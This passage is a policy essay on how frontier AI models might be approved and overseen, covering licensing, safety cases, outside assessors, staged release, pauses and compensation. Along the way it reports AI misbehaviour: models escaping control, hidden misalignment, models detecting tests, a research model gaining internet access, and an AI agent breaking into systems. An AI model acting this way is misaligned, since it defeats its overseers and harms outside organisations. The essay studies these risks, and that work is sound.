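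If each of five companies' AI models had a separate 1 in 10,000 chance per year of escaping its developer's control and causing a catastrophe, withdrawing one model would remove about a fifth of the total risk. The other four companies' carelessness would therefore not excuse the fifth company, unless withdrawing its model made the others more dangerous.

Judging AI systems against their rivals also lets the standard loosen over time. If each new release could be 10% riskier than the one before, ten releases would make the risk 2.6 times as high, and every one of them would have passed. The standard may also be low to begin with. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices, gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

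A fixed baseline keeps approval standards from drifting as AI models improve. One of Anthropic's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons depends on whether a model could replace experts a team would otherwise need, and Anthropic suggests judging this against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. SB 53 excludes information only if people could easily find it outside general-purpose AI models, so a company can't defend a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives it too.

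Anthropic also makes promises that depend on its competitors. If it clearly leads in developing highly capable models, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors have strong safeguards, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, which may be the most dangerous situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but doesn't commit to doing so.

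### Licences and the case against them

Licensing would take the final decision away from the developer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a US Senate committee in 2023 that a new agency could license the most capable models. Anthropic's policy similarly recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

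OpenAI now asks Congress for mandatory rules. *The AI policy window is open* (Lehane, 2026), by the company's chief global affairs officer, calls for common tests, independent assessment and incident reporting for the few companies that build the most capable models. Lehane acknowledges that these companies currently "largely set their own rules". Amodei's outline for legislation consists of risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier.

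A public licensing body would have a better claim to decide than a company. It could hold hearings and publish its reasons, and courts could review its decisions. It would also need staff who understood the models, and most of those people work for the companies. To keep up with new versions, it could license a range of similar models and require a new review only when abilities or safeguards changed substantially, much as California requires one when a robotaxi company adds a new type of road. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that the licence should cover training and internal testing as well.

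If a model would save 1,000 lives a year, delaying it three months for review would result in about 250 additional deaths. Suppose the model also had some chance each year of causing a catastrophe that killed 50 million people. If the review led to a fix that cut that chance by 1 in 200,000, the fix would prevent 250 expected deaths a year and offset the deaths from the delay within a year of use. However, nobody could measure so small an improvement, so a regulator would know how many deaths the delay had caused but might never learn whether the review had reduced the risk.

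Opponents of prior approval have broader objections. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that licensing would concentrate AI in a few companies, leaving society more exposed if one of them failed. They would put more effort into defences that work no matter who builds the model, such as better cybersecurity. Amodei favours legislation but thinks halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

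These objections are strongest against a broad licence. A licence covering only the largest developers would spare small firms, though it might still protect the big ones from new competitors. The objection about foreign competition is harder to answer, since a national licence can keep a foreign model out of the domestic market but can't stop foreign developers from building it. Better defences would help under any system, but they take time to build, and a defence against hacking does little against a new disease.

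Surveys suggest that Americans want more control over AI than they have. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development, and 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems. In a survey that year by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, 64% thought either that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it.

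Those answers support outside testing, but they don't settle how much safety to demand. "Proven safe" could mean 30,000 years without a catastrophe, or it could mean passing a test. Pollsters could learn more by asking about specific numbers, such as whether to release a model that saves 1,000 lives a year if experts put its yearly chance of catastrophe between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000.

### Safety cases and outside assessors

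A safety case can set out why a developer thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, even when a record can't rule one out. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that companies should have to document safety in a structured way before they continue the most advanced training. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers are exploring ways to use tests of safeguards to estimate the remaining risk.

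Anthropic's August 2026 report contains such an argument. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is "very unlikely", and that the company's precautions are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. It gives evidence for each claim and lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as a model recognising that it is being tested.

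An outsider can challenge each step, which is a large improvement on a general assurance. But phrases like "very unlikely" are too vague for the catastrophe calculation. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 1% chance that such misalignment exists, and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the precautions catch it. The chance that it exists and gets past them would be 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.4%. If that were a yearly figure, the model would pass the break-even point of 1 in 50,000 if more than 1 in 200 of those cases ended in 50 million deaths. A safety case with numerical estimates would probably get some of them wrong, but critics could see which ones mattered most.

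Independent assessors are more useful if they have access to information that isn't public. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work inside the company under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a financial stake in the company and lets other reviewers publish their disagreements.

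Neither arrangement gives outsiders a veto. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the company has removed important information from the public version, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Anthropic asks for the reviewer's comments within 30 days of sending the report, but its chief executive and safety officer make the final decision, and the board may consider the report before the review is complete.

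Anthropic also decides whether a model is "highly capable". The test is whether AI could replace the company's researchers or, roughly, double the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met it. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. But if meeting the threshold can depend on a forecast, an outside body should be able to check that forecast.

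### Staged release, behaviour floors and pauses

Developers can also release a model in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes to the public. A company could then add users gradually and watch for problems. With 300,000 users, it would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 100,000 users. A popular service could reach that number quickly, so staged release can keep up with new versions.

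A limited trial works less well for detecting deliberate misuse. If the first users are staff and trusted customers, few of them will try to build a weapon, so a trial without incidents is weak evidence about what happens when criminals get access. Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

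Approval standards could include a behaviour floor alongside any test of average risk. The floor might forbid a model from giving substantial help with biological weapons or breaking into another organisation's systems, however many lives the model saves elsewhere. This would protect outsiders who get little benefit from the model. A public body should choose the floors, because a strict one has drawbacks too. A model that refused every question about dangerous viruses would be of little use to people developing vaccines.

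A minimum safety standard must set an acceptable failure rate, since no developer can prove that a model will never fail. If a safeguard fails once in 100,000 attempts and attackers make a million attempts, about ten will succeed. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 varied attempts without a failure. Automated testing can do this, but the result means little if real attackers use methods the testers didn't think of, or if the model behaves better because it detects that it is being tested.

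Suspension rules would be most credible if companies or regulators announced them before anything went wrong. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It says it can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that its safety measures could keep up.

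These pauses show that stopping is practical, at least for a while. If a company published its restart test in advance, such as withstanding a fixed number of expert attacks, outsiders could check that it resumed because the danger had fallen and not because a competitor was catching up. Companies could also limit the harm to users by going back to an older version. But a company can't take back copies of a model that people have downloaded. Guidant had a similar problem once its defibrillators were inside patients. A company therefore needs stronger evidence before it releases a model for download.

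### Investigating incidents and paying victims

Near misses may be the best real-world evidence about catastrophes, because they happen far more often. An independent investigator with the power to demand records could find out how close each near miss came to disaster and warn other developers. Cruise chose and paid the firms that examined its conduct after the crash. OpenAI likewise ran its own investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, although outsiders had been harmed.

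Lehane supports requiring companies to tell organisations promptly when a model breaks into their systems, and also supports federal reporting of other serious incidents. SB 53 already requires companies to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reporting costs little and doesn't delay releases. But a company may not notice an incident or may classify it as minor, so investigators would also need to examine a sample of the company's logs.

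No-fault compensation would work best for AI injuries whose cause can be established. The American vaccine scheme can presume the cause of an injury from its type and timing, but these don't indicate whether a chatbot caused the suicide of someone who had talked to it for months. When an AI agent deletes a company's files or breaks into its network, investigators can use the logs to establish what happened, so a fund could start with harms like these. Prompt payment would be fair to the injured and would not require deciding whether the model did more good than harm.

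Neither a fund nor an insurer could pay for the catastrophe in the earlier example. At the vaccine scheme's rate of $250,000 per death, 50 million deaths would cost $12.5 trillion, roughly a tenth of the world's yearly output. Many of the people entitled to the money would also have died.

Charging developers for the risk is easier to imagine. If the annual chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, the expected payout would be $1.25 billion a year, which a very large company could afford. If a government charged that as an annual fee, a developer that halved the risk would save $625 million a year. Officials would still have to estimate the risk to set the fee, and the developer would have a strong reason to argue for a low estimate. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed using the courts instead. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, a court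 would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the company had risked. Developers would then pay for some of the risk before a catastrophe that might leave no one to compensate.
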